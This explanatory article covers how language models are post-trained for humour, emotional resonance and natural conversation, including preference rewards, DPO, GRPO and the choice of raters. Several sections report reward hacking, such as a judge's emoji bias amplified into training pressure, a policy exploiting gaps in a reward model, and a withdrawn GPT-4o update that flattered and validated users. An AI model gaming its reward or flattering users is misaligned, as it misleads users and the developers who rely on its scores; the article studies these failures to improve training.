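# Training language models for humour, emotional resonance and natural conversation

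## What is being trained and how a judgement becomes a reward

A large language model first learns by predicting the next word across a very large amount of text. The resulting model writes fluently and contains a great deal of knowledge, but it doesn't reliably answer people and may follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, in a phase called post-training. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, credits one part of that phase, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the warm and engaging manner that people now expect of chat models. Humour, emotional resonance and natural conversation make up much of that manner.

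As a training target, humour means being funny to a particular user at a particular moment. A joke that comedians would enjoy fails if the user only wanted an answer, so holding a joke back can be part of doing well. Emotional resonance is the user's sense that a reply shows an understanding of what they feel and fits it. Conversational naturalness is how well a reply fits the exchange in length, tone and timing, without seeming scripted. People often confuse naturalness with human-likeness, which is how readily they take a reply for a person's, but a reply can be natural even when it obviously comes from a machine. All three definitions depend on someone's reaction, which is a large part of why they are hard to make stricter.

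### One message, three replies

Suppose a user writes: "My code finally works. It only took eleven hours and my will to live." A model might produce any of these:

- A joke that fits: "Congratulations. Check your git history, the will to live is probably still in there somewhere around hour three." (Git keeps old versions of a programmer's files, so that deleted work is recoverable.)
- Stock sympathy: "I'm so sorry you went through that. Debugging can be really frustrating, and your feelings are completely valid."
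- A flat but correct reply: "Good. Consider adding tests so that the bug does not come back."

The git joke plays along with the exaggeration and congratulates the user in passing. The stock sympathy addresses a feeling, but probably the wrong one, since the user sounds tired and rather pleased. The flat reply gives sound advice but leaves half the message unanswered. Whether warmth works depends on the message. The RLHF Book compares a blunt reply with a warm one for a user who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, and there an opening that acknowledges the stress seems right. Much the same opening sounds generic in reply to the eleven-hours message.

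The target is the quality the developer wants, in this case that the programmer laughs, or at least feels in good company. Developers can't observe this directly for every reply in a training run, so training rewards a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a rater's score, a checklist or a click on a thumbs-up button. A stated procedure for turning a reply into a score is an operational definition of the quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a proxy misspecified when it doesn't rank replies in the same order as the target. A scoring rule that gives points for naming the user's emotion could easily rank the stock sympathy above the git joke. It would then be misspecified for this message, even if it worked well on others.

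### From examples to scores

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect conversations with good replies and train the model to predict those replies word by word. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, explains that the training error normally covers only the assistant's side, so the model learns how to respond and not how to ask. Between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples can be enough for one domain. To teach the joke, a developer would add the eleven-hours message to the data with the git reply beneath it. This gives the model a reply to imitate, but the example doesn't show that the joke is better than the stock sympathy or which feature made it work, so the model may just pick up a habit of mentioning git.

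Comparisons carry the missing information. They are also easier to get, because people can say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, adds that developers turn to preferences where no right answer exists, as with which poem is better or which tone is kinder. From many such choices a developer trains a reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, the score $r$. The Bradley–Terry rule, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

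$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \text{sigmoid}(r(a) - r(b)), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the git joke and the stock sympathy have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks the joke is 50%. If the joke scores 1 point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change them, and a reward of 3.1 is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

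The rule is convenient, but its assumptions prevent it from representing a circle of preferences in which joke A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also does not distinguish between raters who are sharply divided and raters who all have the same slight preference, a difference that matters a good deal for humour. If 60% of choices favour the git joke, its lead is about 0.4 points whether six raters laughed and four winced, or all ten leaned slightly towards it and would each have picked it six times in ten.

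Human comparisons are expensive (a typical contract for several batches costs about $500,000, according to Lambert), so developers often use a judge model instead. This is a language model instructed to score or compare replies, often using a rubric, a written list of criteria. It needs no new training for each quality. But according to Wang and colleagues, the reward then compresses another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. Judge models can also be inconsistent. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same content receiving different scores when only its presentation changes.

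### From scores to a changed model

Reinforcement learning puts the scores to use. The policy, meaning the model in training, writes replies, the reward model or judge model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The usual objective is

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{reference})$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly this movement is penalised. Without the penalty, training could push the policy towards replies unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

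Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut (DPO) that needs no separate reward model. They showed that the best policy for this objective already implies a reward for each reply: $\beta$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the user's message. That last term cancels when two replies to the same message meet in the Bradley–Terry rule. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on ranked pairs:

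$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

In this example, the git joke is the preferred reply, the stock sympathy is the rejected one, and $\beta = 0.1$. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance of preferring the joke is 50%. After the policy doubles the joke's probability and halves the sympathy's, the implied chance is only about 53%, so training still pushes strongly towards the joke. The push is strongest on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

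In its basic form DPO works from a fixed set of pairs. If the policy develops a new verbal tic halfway through training, no pair in the set condemns it. Methods that score fresh replies avoid this, and on mathematics problems *DeepSeekMath* (2024) found that a method trained on the current policy's answers pulled ahead of its fixed-data counterpart later in training. The same paper introduced group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The older standard, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second model of comparable size to estimate how well a reply ought to score. GRPO samples a group of replies to one message and uses the group's own average:

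$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the eleven-hours message. The stock sympathy scores 0.2, two versions of the flat reply score 0.4 each, and the git joke scores 0.6. The mean is 0.4, so the replies differ from it by −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2. The squares of those differences average 0.02, so the standard deviation is about 0.141. Dividing the differences by it gives advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. (This follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which uses the group size, four, as the divisor in the standard deviation; using three would give ±1.22.) The update makes the joke more likely and the stock sympathy less likely, and does not push the flat replies either way. Every token of a reply receives the same advantage, so the word "Congratulations" in the joke gets as much credit as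 the punchline.

### How a tiny bias becomes a full-sized push

Now suppose the four replies are equally good, but the judge model adds 0.001 points for each emoji. The replies contain zero, one, one and two emoji.

| What differs between the replies | Scores | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −0.2, 0, 0, +0.2 |
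| Emoji only | 0.400, 0.401, 0.401, 0.402 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −0.001, 0, 0, +0.001 |

The differences in score are 200 times smaller, but the push on the model is the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two replies, the division keeps only which one scored higher. Four identical scores teach the model nothing, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such a group silent. A difference in the third decimal place is enough to produce a full-strength push.

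Random error in the judge's scores is magnified in the same way. It can flip the sign of an advantage, so that training makes the better reply less likely, but over thousands of messages these errors partly cancel. A consistent liking for emoji doesn't cancel, because it pushes in the same direction each time. Both kinds of error matter less when the replies in a group really differ in quality. In the group that ran from 0.2 to 0.6, a bonus of 0.001 per emoji would shift the advantages by about 0.01. The errors matter most when replies are nearly tied, and training may well produce more near-ties, because it tends to make replies alike. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found that GRPO cut a small open model's average number of distinct answers on a novelty test from 5.28 to 2.08.

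The obvious remedy is to leave the division out, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* with a variant called Dr. GRPO. They argued that the division gives extra weight to questions whose rewards barely differ. Li and colleagues tried leaving it out on general chat prompts with a learned reward model. The win rate on creative-writing prompts, judged by GPT-4o, rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, and the number of distinct answers rose slightly. When they combined GRPO with a reward for diversity, dropping the division made no clear difference to the creative-writing result but helped on their other measures.

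The evidence on the division is mixed. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender models, showed that it can give one person's vote out of 40 the same advantage as a unanimous choice, and one run that used it diverged. But the study treats the magnified single vote as a worst case, and scaling by group helped a 2-billion-parameter model. For a judge of jokes, whose scores are noisy and often close together, leaving the division out looks like the safer default. The preference for emoji still affects training, but only at its original, much smaller size.

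### When the proxy gives way

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Lambert's *Lecture 9* traces this version to Keith Hoskin in 1996. The "target" here is what people aim at, which in training is the proxy. For example, emoji and good humour may go together in ordinary chat, where friendly writers use both. Once training rewards emoji, the policy can use them without the humour.

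Reward hacking means gaining reward through features that the proxy favours but the target does not. It doesn't require intent, and in the emoji example it follows from arithmetic alone. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal treatment in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, across all policies that choose with some randomness, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle.

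*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more practical definition of reward hacking. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. By this standard, a model that uses more emoji but is still funnier than before has not hacked the reward. The looser definition is easier to use for humour, because applying the stricter one would require measuring true funniness. Finding how far a run can go before the proxy stops tracking the target requires monitoring during training.

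In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o chat model and withdrew it three days later because the model validated almost anything users told it. According to Lambert's summary of the company's account, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the main rewards. The update had done well in offline tests, and users in trial comparisons had preferred it to the previous version.

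Rewards are easier to compute in mathematics. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, by Lambert, gives the example of adding up all the prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the model's final answer, compare it with 77 and return 1 or 0. For programming tasks, the model's code is run against tests. As Wang and colleagues note, such checks ignore how the model reached its answer, so a lucky guess earns full marks, although a wrong answer still earns none.

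The git joke has no equivalent of 77, a correct answer to check against. The same joke could puzzle a user who has never heard of git, bore one who has already heard it, or be a bad mistake if "my will to live" were not a figure of speech. When GRPO compares a group of mathematics answers, their scores differ because some are right and others wrong, and Li and colleagues found that dividing by the spread of those scores neither helped nor hurt. In a group of four jokes, the spread reflects both the judge's taste and its bias, and nothing in GRPO separates the two.

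## Why these qualities resist a definition

A developer could try to write a mark scheme for jokes by describing what makes a reply funny, then scoring each reply against the description. The same plan might work for emotional resonance and naturalness. But training requires a ranking, and the dictionary definitions of these words aren't enough to rank three replies to the eleven-hours message. A definition that is enough is hard to write for several separate reasons, some of which are less serious than they look.

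### Funny to whom?

Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, read the git joke. Ana says it is funny and Ben says it isn't. If they were arguing about whether git keeps deleted work, one of them would be wrong and could look up the answer. Neither seems to be wrong about the joke. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person judges that something is so, another judges that it is not, and neither has made a mistake. *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) lists comedy and food among the subjects on which people ordinarily believe this can happen.

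Kölbel sets out, as a formal proof, a short argument that if Ana thinks a joke is funny and Ben thinks it isn't, one of them has made a mistake. The joke is either funny or not. If it is, Ben believes something untrue, and if it isn't, Ana does. Believing something untrue is a mistake. A realist about humour accepts the conclusion and adds that we may never find out who is wrong. Kölbel objects that this doesn't explain why people treat a dispute over whether sardines are tasty quite differently from a dispute over how many people are in a room.

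Ana and Ben may be disagreeing about a single claim, even if each seems to mean only "funny to me". Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, considers the words "fun" and "tasty". If John says that he is a doctor, Mary doesn't contradict him by answering "No, I'm not a doctor", so her "no" is out of place. But if he says that the chili is tasty, she can normally answer "No, it isn't". Lasersohn concludes that the two speakers are discussing the same claim, which can be true relative to one of them and false relative to the other. "Funny" seems to behave the same way. Philosophers haven't settled the matter, and *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* names several, including Cappelen and Hawthorne, who don't accept even the appearance of faultless disagreement.

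A developer doesn't have to wait for this debate to end. Unless the realist is right that a joke is funny or unfunny regardless of who reads it, "Is this reply funny?" has no answer until the reader is specified, and a reward that depends only on the message and the reply leaves the reader out. A reward model trained on pooled choices predicts which joke a crowd would pick. That prediction is useful when the next user is a stranger, but it doesn't prove that a reader who disagrees is wrong. Lasersohn makes the same point about roller coasters: someone who has ridden one and disliked it won't change her mind after seeing survey results.

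Some disagreements about taste involve errors. In one of Kölbel's examples, a man who has forgotten what an actress looked like misjudges how pretty she was, and a photograph could correct his mistake. A rater who has never heard of git is in much the same position when judging the git joke, so pooling that rater's vote with Ben's mixes the effects of missing information with those of taste.

"Funny" may still be definable. Levinson (1998), in *Humour*, proposes that a thing is humorous if it is disposed to produce mirth in appropriate people who grasp it, and not for some ulterior reason. This definition may well be correct, but it can't be used to score humour until somebody chooses the appropriate people.

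### What theories of humour leave out

A rubric could still work if some list of features made most readers laugh most of the time, and theories of humour seem a likely source for such a list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*, the dominant theory traces humour to incongruity, a violation of our usual mental patterns and expectations. Some psychologists add that the pleasure comes from resolving the incongruity. Mae West, for example, praised marriage as an institution but added that she was "not ready for an institution". The last word puzzles the listener, who then finds its other meaning.

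Incongruity is not enough for humour, because a violated expectation can also produce fear, disgust or anger. *Differentiating what is humorous from what is not* counts at least four uses of "incongruity" in the literature: surprise, juxtaposition, atypicality and violation. In *Benign Violations*, McGraw and Warren (2010) proposed stricter conditions, which they present as necessary and jointly sufficient: a person is amused when a situation strikes them as a violation of how the world ought to be and, at the same time, as benign.

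Another possible reply to the eleven-hours message is "Eleven hours? Sounds like you have commitment issues." The pun on "commit", git's term for saving a version, sets up an incongruity and resolves it. Teasing someone who is tired is a small violation, and this teasing is plainly harmless. The reply therefore seems to meet the conditions of both theories, yet many programmers would groan at it.

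McGraw and Warren's own experiments allow for such cases. They asked 66 people on a university campus to read four short scenarios in two versions. In one scenario, a father tells his son to do whatever he wishes with his ashes, and the son either snorts them or buries them. People reported laughing at 44% of the versions with a violation and 5% of those without. In a second study, an observer watched 73 other people read one version of the ashes story. Of those who said they could see the act as both wrong and not wrong, 44% smiled or laughed, compared with 13% of the rest.

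These large differences support the idea that benign violations help. They are much weaker evidence that the conditions are sufficient, since more than half of the people who could see both sides showed no amusement. A defender of the theory could reasonably reply that people who can read an act in two ways are not necessarily struck by both at once, and that people can be amused without smiling. But the conditions would then depend on what happens in the reader's mind, which a judge model that scores text cannot check. New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), reporting on later work by the same two researchers, gave a weaker version of the claim, that the conditions are "typically sufficient".

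The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Humor* separates the question of what it is to be amused from the question of which features would be enough for something to be found funny. The article calls the second the "Holy Grail" of humour studies. After 2,500 years, philosophers have reached little consensus even on what humour is, and a good definition would not have to specify those features. A rubric writer needs to know them, or at least enough of them to rank one joke above another.

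### When the same line wounds

If the user had written, an hour before the eleven-hours message, that they were struggling to find reasons to carry on, the same git joke would be cruel. A definition can allow for this without much difficulty, because the scorer can read the whole conversation and ask whether the reply fits it. But the conversation doesn't always contain the information needed to judge the reply, as two more of McGraw and Warren's studies show.

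In one study, 36 students read a deliberately tasteless story about a man and his kitten. The story amused 61% of them when the kitten purred and 28% when it whined. In the other, 39 students read about a church that raffled off a large SUV to promote itself. The story amused 92% of those who never went to church and 62% of those who did, although the two groups were about equally likely to be disgusted. The samples are small, but they illustrate a problem for a judge model, which could tell from the text whether the kitten purred or whined but not whether the person reading the church story went to church.

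Professional comedy has the same difficulty on a larger scale. In Castanet's *Can AI ever be funny?*, the comedy scholar Michelle Robinson grants that chatbots have mastered the "basic grammar of jokes", but finds that they fail to match a joke's provocation to the current moment. She admits she isn't totally sure what is missing. Newer models may do better, but anyone writing a rubric would still have to specify the missing quality, which Robinson can't fully identify.

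### Once people recognise the formula

A joke is usually less funny the second time because the listener already knows the punchline, even though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the punchline still violates ordinary expectations. Stock sympathy also loses its effect with repetition. "Your feelings are completely valid" may comfort someone who has never read it before, but by the fifth time it sounds formulaic.

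This makes a written definition partly self-defeating. Suppose a rubric writer notices that programmers enjoy jokes about git history, and awards a point for them. Training then makes the jokes common, users see one every week, and the jokes stop being funny because the rubric rewarded them. The git jokes were funny when the rubric writer noticed them, unlike the emoji in the previous section, which were never the source of the humour.

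Models can settle into stock material even without such a rubric. *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) cites a 2023 study of ChatGPT in which more than 90% of 1,008 generated jokes repeated the same 25. This count shows how narrow a model's repertoire can become, but it doesn't measure how fast people tire of the jokes. A definition of humour could require that the reader hasn't met the joke too often, but a scorer that sees one reply at a time can't check this.

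### Feeling understood

Emotional resonance is the recipient's own sense that a reply has understood them, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask them. They have some authority on the question, but only about how the reply feels to them now. Lasersohn remarks that if Mary says a ride isn't fun for her and John denies it, he is claiming to know her mind better than she does. But Mary doesn't have the same authority about what she will be glad of tomorrow, or what she would enjoy on a ride she hasn't tried.

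A chat model's user can sincerely ask for blunt criticism and then resent it, or enjoy flattery and later wish the model had been franker. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that users had preferred in trial comparisons, which suggests that developers should not rely on immediate preferences alone. What someone wants can also change during a conversation, so the answer a developer gets depends partly on when they ask.

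People can also have mixed reactions. Of the students who read about the purring kitten, 56% reported being both amused and disgusted, which a single question about whether they liked the story would not have shown. A message of sympathy might leave someone feeling both comforted and slightly patronised.

A user can also feel understood by a reply that misread them. The programmer who spent eleven hours on the code may be proud and a little tired. A reply that assumes they are distraught is wrong, but if it is kind enough, they might still feel understood. The developer has to decide whether that counts as success, and asking more users won't settle it. But the user is still the best source on whether a reply felt right at the time, since a third party rating the same conversation has to guess.

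### Three senses of "natural"

Calling a reply "natural" might mean that a person could have written it, that it fits the exchange, or that it doesn't sound scripted. If a user describes a tiring eleven hours at work, a stock expression of sympathy could easily have come from a person, but it fits badly and sounds scripted. The reply "I don't get tired, so I can't compare, but eleven hours sounds brutal" fits rather well, even though it obviously comes from a machine.

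Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, measured how far researchers had conflated such senses. They reviewed 165 papers that included some form of human evaluation, published between 2000 and 2019 at two conferences on text generation. The papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality. For each evaluation, the team tried to work out what the researchers had measured, whatever they had called it.

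| What Howcroft and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Different names for qualities | 204 |
| Distinct qualities behind those names | 71 |
| Evaluations that gave no definition of the quality | 279 of 478 |
| Evaluations that did not report the question put to raters | 311 of 478 |
| Different meanings of "naturalness" | 6 |
| Different meanings of "fluency" | 15 |

Some papers used "naturalness" to mean clarity, some to mean human-likeness, and some to mean a mixture that included grammar or readability. In their glossary, Howcroft and colleagues define a text as human-like to the degree that a human could have produced it, and as natural to the degree that a native speaker would be likely to use it in the same situation. Even the second definition fits a chat model imperfectly, because a model can truthfully say that it doesn't get tired, which a native speaker wouldn't say.

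The exact counts are uncertain because the team's members often disagreed about which quality a paper had measured. Their agreement reached 0.25 at best, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute this partly to the papers' vagueness, which is also their main finding. The papers also predate today's chat models. Still, this vagueness looks easier to fix than the other obstacles to a definition. Howcroft and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the name of the quality, its definition and the exact question that raters answered. A developer who writes "fits the exchange in length, tone and timing" instead of "natural" has already removed much of the confusion.

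Their scheme also shows how wording can change the target. It classes "humorous" as a property of a text and "is amused" as an effect on a reader. A rater could readily call the commitment pun humorous, because it is plainly a joke, without being amused by it.

### Recognising without defining

People who can't define "funny" can still say which of two replies made them laugh. The main solution is to train models on such judgements instead of writing a definition. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out to handle tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but can't necessarily demonstrate it. Their best-known example is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. To write a reward for it by hand, they would have had to describe a backflip in terms of positions, angles and speeds, and it was unclear to them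 how to do that.

They compared pairs of video clips instead, each showing one or two seconds of the robot's movement. For each pair, a person marked one clip as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A reward model scored each clip by adding up the rewards for its individual moments, and learned to predict people's choices from these scores using the Bradley–Terry rule. The model also included a 10% chance that a person answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy comparisons. Meanwhile the robot trained on the predicted rewards, and its new attempts supplied new clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and do it again.

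The researchers also tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks where the true reward was known but withheld from training. With 700 comparisons, the robots came close to the results of training on the true reward. For most of those tasks, the raters were contractors who had been given one or two sentences of instructions. The team found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. This is strong evidence that a reward doesn't need a written definition.

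It hardly matters, however, that the researchers judged the backflip themselves, because almost anyone who watches the video would agree on whether the robot has flipped. The choice of judge matters more for jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov trained models to predict which of two jokes people would prefer, using 17 features such as wordplay, exaggeration and dark humour. The judgements came from Reddit votes, paid assessors, and visitors to Humor Arena, a site where people compare jokes written by language models. The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

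| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on paid assessors | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid assessors | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit votes predicted those votes well but did no better than chance on the other two sources. Differences in taste may not fully explain the drop, because the sources also contain different jokes, and visibility and timing affect Reddit votes. The model trained on paid assessors' choices did better at predicting Reddit votes than at predicting the assessors' choices, which suggests that the groups share some preferences and that the assessors' choices were noisy.

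Tikhonov and Ivanov doubt that any universal definition of funniness would be enough for training, but they expect progress from better models of what particular audiences prefer. Their system came first in English and Chinese in a 2026 joke-writing contest with human judges. Levinson argues that no combination of incongruity, superiority and relief captures even the concept of mirth. A high score on Humor Arena would not refute this, but developers don't need to know what mirth is. The first row of the table is a more serious problem for them, because it shows how badly a measure that works for one audience can fail for another.

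The timing of the comparisons also matters. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited what was missing. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endlessly repeating rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training guards against this. It can also show when a joke has gone stale, because a rater who has seen the git line twenty times can report that it has, if asked again.

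Raters also need enough context. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were often easier to compare because they gave more of it. Their method failed to beat the first level of the game Qbert with human feedback, possibly because short clips of it are confusing. A rater who sees the git joke without the messages before it may be similarly confused.

Finally, a comparison ranks only the replies shown to the rater. Humor Arena let visitors answer that both jokes were good or both were bad, but Tikhonov and Ivanov left those answers out when they trained their models. A model could learn from the remaining answers which of two jokes people preferred, but not whether either was good. When a user only wants a bug fixed, the better reply may be one without a joke, and a rater can choose it only if it is in the pair.

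## Choosing whose judgement counts

Comparisons let a developer train a model towards a quality that nobody has defined, but the developer has to decide who makes the comparisons, what to ask those people, and whether to pool their answers. Any of these choices can change which reply to the eleven-hours message earns the highest reward.

### The user or an onlooker

The user is the best judge of whether a reply was funny or showed understanding, since an onlooker has to guess. But users normally see one reply and move on without rating it. A reaction button collects some ratings, but only from users who choose to click it, and they may like a reply because it flattered them.

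Paid onlookers can compare many replies to one message, and several of them can judge the same pair. They are probably good enough for judging much of conversational naturalness, since anyone who reads the exchange can see that a reply is three paragraphs too long. For humour, onlookers asked "Which reply is funnier?" give their own taste, but if asked "Which reply would this user find funnier?" they predict the user's. If the instructions don't specify which is wanted, the data will contain a mixture of both.

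A judge model is also an onlooker. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models predict what people find funny. It used logs from an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a prompt with deliberately tasteless cards. In each round, a player saw one prompt and ten cards and picked the funniest card. The players were playing for fun rather than working as hired raters, so their picks are close to a recipient's own judgement. Five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) each played 4,947 of these rounds twice, with the cards in a different order the second time.

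| Comparison | How often both chose the same card |
|---|---|
| Random guess and player | 10% |
| Model and player | 13–18% |
| Rule based on each card's general popularity, and player | 19% |
| Statistical model trained on players' choices, and player | 20% |
| Two different models | 21–45% |
| One model and itself, after reshuffling | 50–63% |

The language models' low match with players may be partly because one person's pick among ten cards is hard to predict. Even a statistical model trained on players' choices matched only 20% of their picks, and the logs don't show how often two people would pick the same card. Still, a simple popularity rule did better than all five language models.

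The agreement between models is more worrying for training, because a developer who finds that two judge models agree fairly often could wrongly conclude that both match users' preferences. Some of the agreement came from shared habits. Four of the five models chose cards with bodily humour in 31–40% of rounds, compared with 21% for players, and all five chose political and social cards about half as often as players did. For three of the models, the cards' topics and positions predicted more than a third of choices without the prompt. Newer models may match people better, but a developer would have to check them against people to find out.

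### A crowd or an expert

The largest body of human judgements about humour comes from *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers write captions for a cartoon. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released eight years of votes from the contest in *Humor in AI*. The dataset covers 365 contests, more than 2.2 million captions and about 284 million ratings.

The magazine's staff first remove captions that are offensive, contain personal information or are not humorous. People then vote online, rating one caption at a time as unfunny (1 point), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). An algorithm decides which caption to show next. In its standard form, it picks the caption with the highest value of

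$$\text{average rating so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4N^2)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of ratings that the caption already has. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it falls from about 0.49 after 85 ratings to 0.19 after 821. Every caption therefore gets a chance, but voters soon see mostly the promising ones. The top 5% of captions received 821 ratings on average and the bottom half about 85. This saves votes and keeps the task entertaining, at the price of averages for weak captions that are roughly three times as uncertain. The editors choose the finalists after seeing the ratings.

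The average caption scored 1.21, and even the ten best in each contest averaged only 1.82, which is below "somewhat funny". An average of 1.82 could mean that 82% of voters found a caption somewhat funny and the rest found it unfunny, or that 41% found it funny and 59% found it unfunny. A developer who keeps only the average can't tell a mildly funny caption from a divisive one.

Individual moods and slips average out in a crowd this large, so its ranking is a dependable record of what these voters like. But the voters chose to spend time rating *New Yorker* captions, and other crowds have different tastes. Zhang and colleagues showed paid workers a top-ten caption beside one ranked around 1,000th and asked which was funnier. The workers picked the higher-ranked caption 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because the team compared one person's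 taste with an average over hundreds of people.

Experts matched the voters much more often. Choosing between ten top captions and ten from around rank 1,000, a former cartoon editor of the magazine agreed with the voters 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for paid workers. That is only one expert, with unusual knowledge of this audience. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested five experts on single pairs of captions. The experts matched the voters 78% of the time on average when a winning caption was paired with one ranked 1,000th, and 62% when the captions ranked 30th and 300th. Bob Mankoff, who created the contest and co-authored both studies, did best.

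However, the experts did not all share one standard. Two experts chosen at random would agree on 77% of the easier pairs and 68% of the harder ones. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.36 and 0.23, where 1 is perfect. An expert was about as likely to disagree with another expert as with the crowd.

The magazine's editors and its voters also differ, although the evidence is indirect. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) asked three people to pick the better of two captions, one of which had been a favourite of either the voters or the editors. They picked the voters' favourite 84% of the time but the editors' only 65%. Two of the three were on the research team, and each person judged only about 100 pairs, so the exact figures matter less than the gap. Hessel and colleagues suggest that the voters may be the more reliable target because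 there are so many more of them.

The choice of judge can decide what a developer concludes about a model. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared captions by Claude 3 Opus with the ten best human captions. Paid workers preferred the model's captions 35% of the time. The former editor preferred them 1.6% of the time, partly because he found the human captions more concise. The model is long out of date, but judges could disagree in the same way about a newer one.

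Using votes from a large crowd doesn't prevent reward hacking either. When the same team trained a small model against a reward model built from those votes, the small model's average reward rose from 0.03 to 0.26 between the 10th and 50th iterations, while its win rate against middling human captions, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, fell from 25% to 5%.

Experts may be more useful when the developer wants to predict how an unavailable audience would react. Toplyn and Amir (2026), in *JEST*, recruited seven television joke writers, who had spent years hearing studio audiences laugh or stay silent. The writers rated 80 short conversational jokes and non-jokes from 0 to 3 for how funny typical American adults would find them. Agreement among all seven was 0.40, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. Toplyn and Amir then kept the three writers whose ratings spread most evenly over the scale, and agreement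 rose to 0.68. These three were also more generous, which Toplyn and Amir argue suits a chat system that ought to respond warmly to users' jokes. But three raters who resemble each other will agree more whether or not they are right, and no audience rated the jokes because performing them to enough live audiences would have been too expensive.

### A score or a comparison

The seven writers all read the same 80 texts, but their average ratings ranged from 0.35 to 1.74. A 1 from the strictest writer could be higher praise than a 2 from the most generous. If a developer pools such scores, the reward for a joke depends partly on who rated it. Asking each rater to compare two replies avoids this problem, because a strict rater is strict about both.

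Comparisons also seem to help models that act as judges. Tikhonov and Ivanov, whose preference models appeared in the previous section, had a language model describe jokes by 17 features, either by rating each joke separately or by identifying which of two jokes had more of each feature. They then used the descriptions to predict which joke people had preferred.

| Source of human choices | Jokes described separately | Jokes described in pairs |
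|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 63% | 83% |
| Paid assessors | 58% | 64% |
| Humor Arena | 45% | 77% |

However, scoring requires fewer judgements than comparing pairs. A rater can give 50 candidate jokes one score each, but those jokes form 1,225 possible pairs. Choosing pairs carefully reduces the number considerably, though not to 50. A rater can also use scores to show that every candidate is bad, which a plain comparison doesn't allow.

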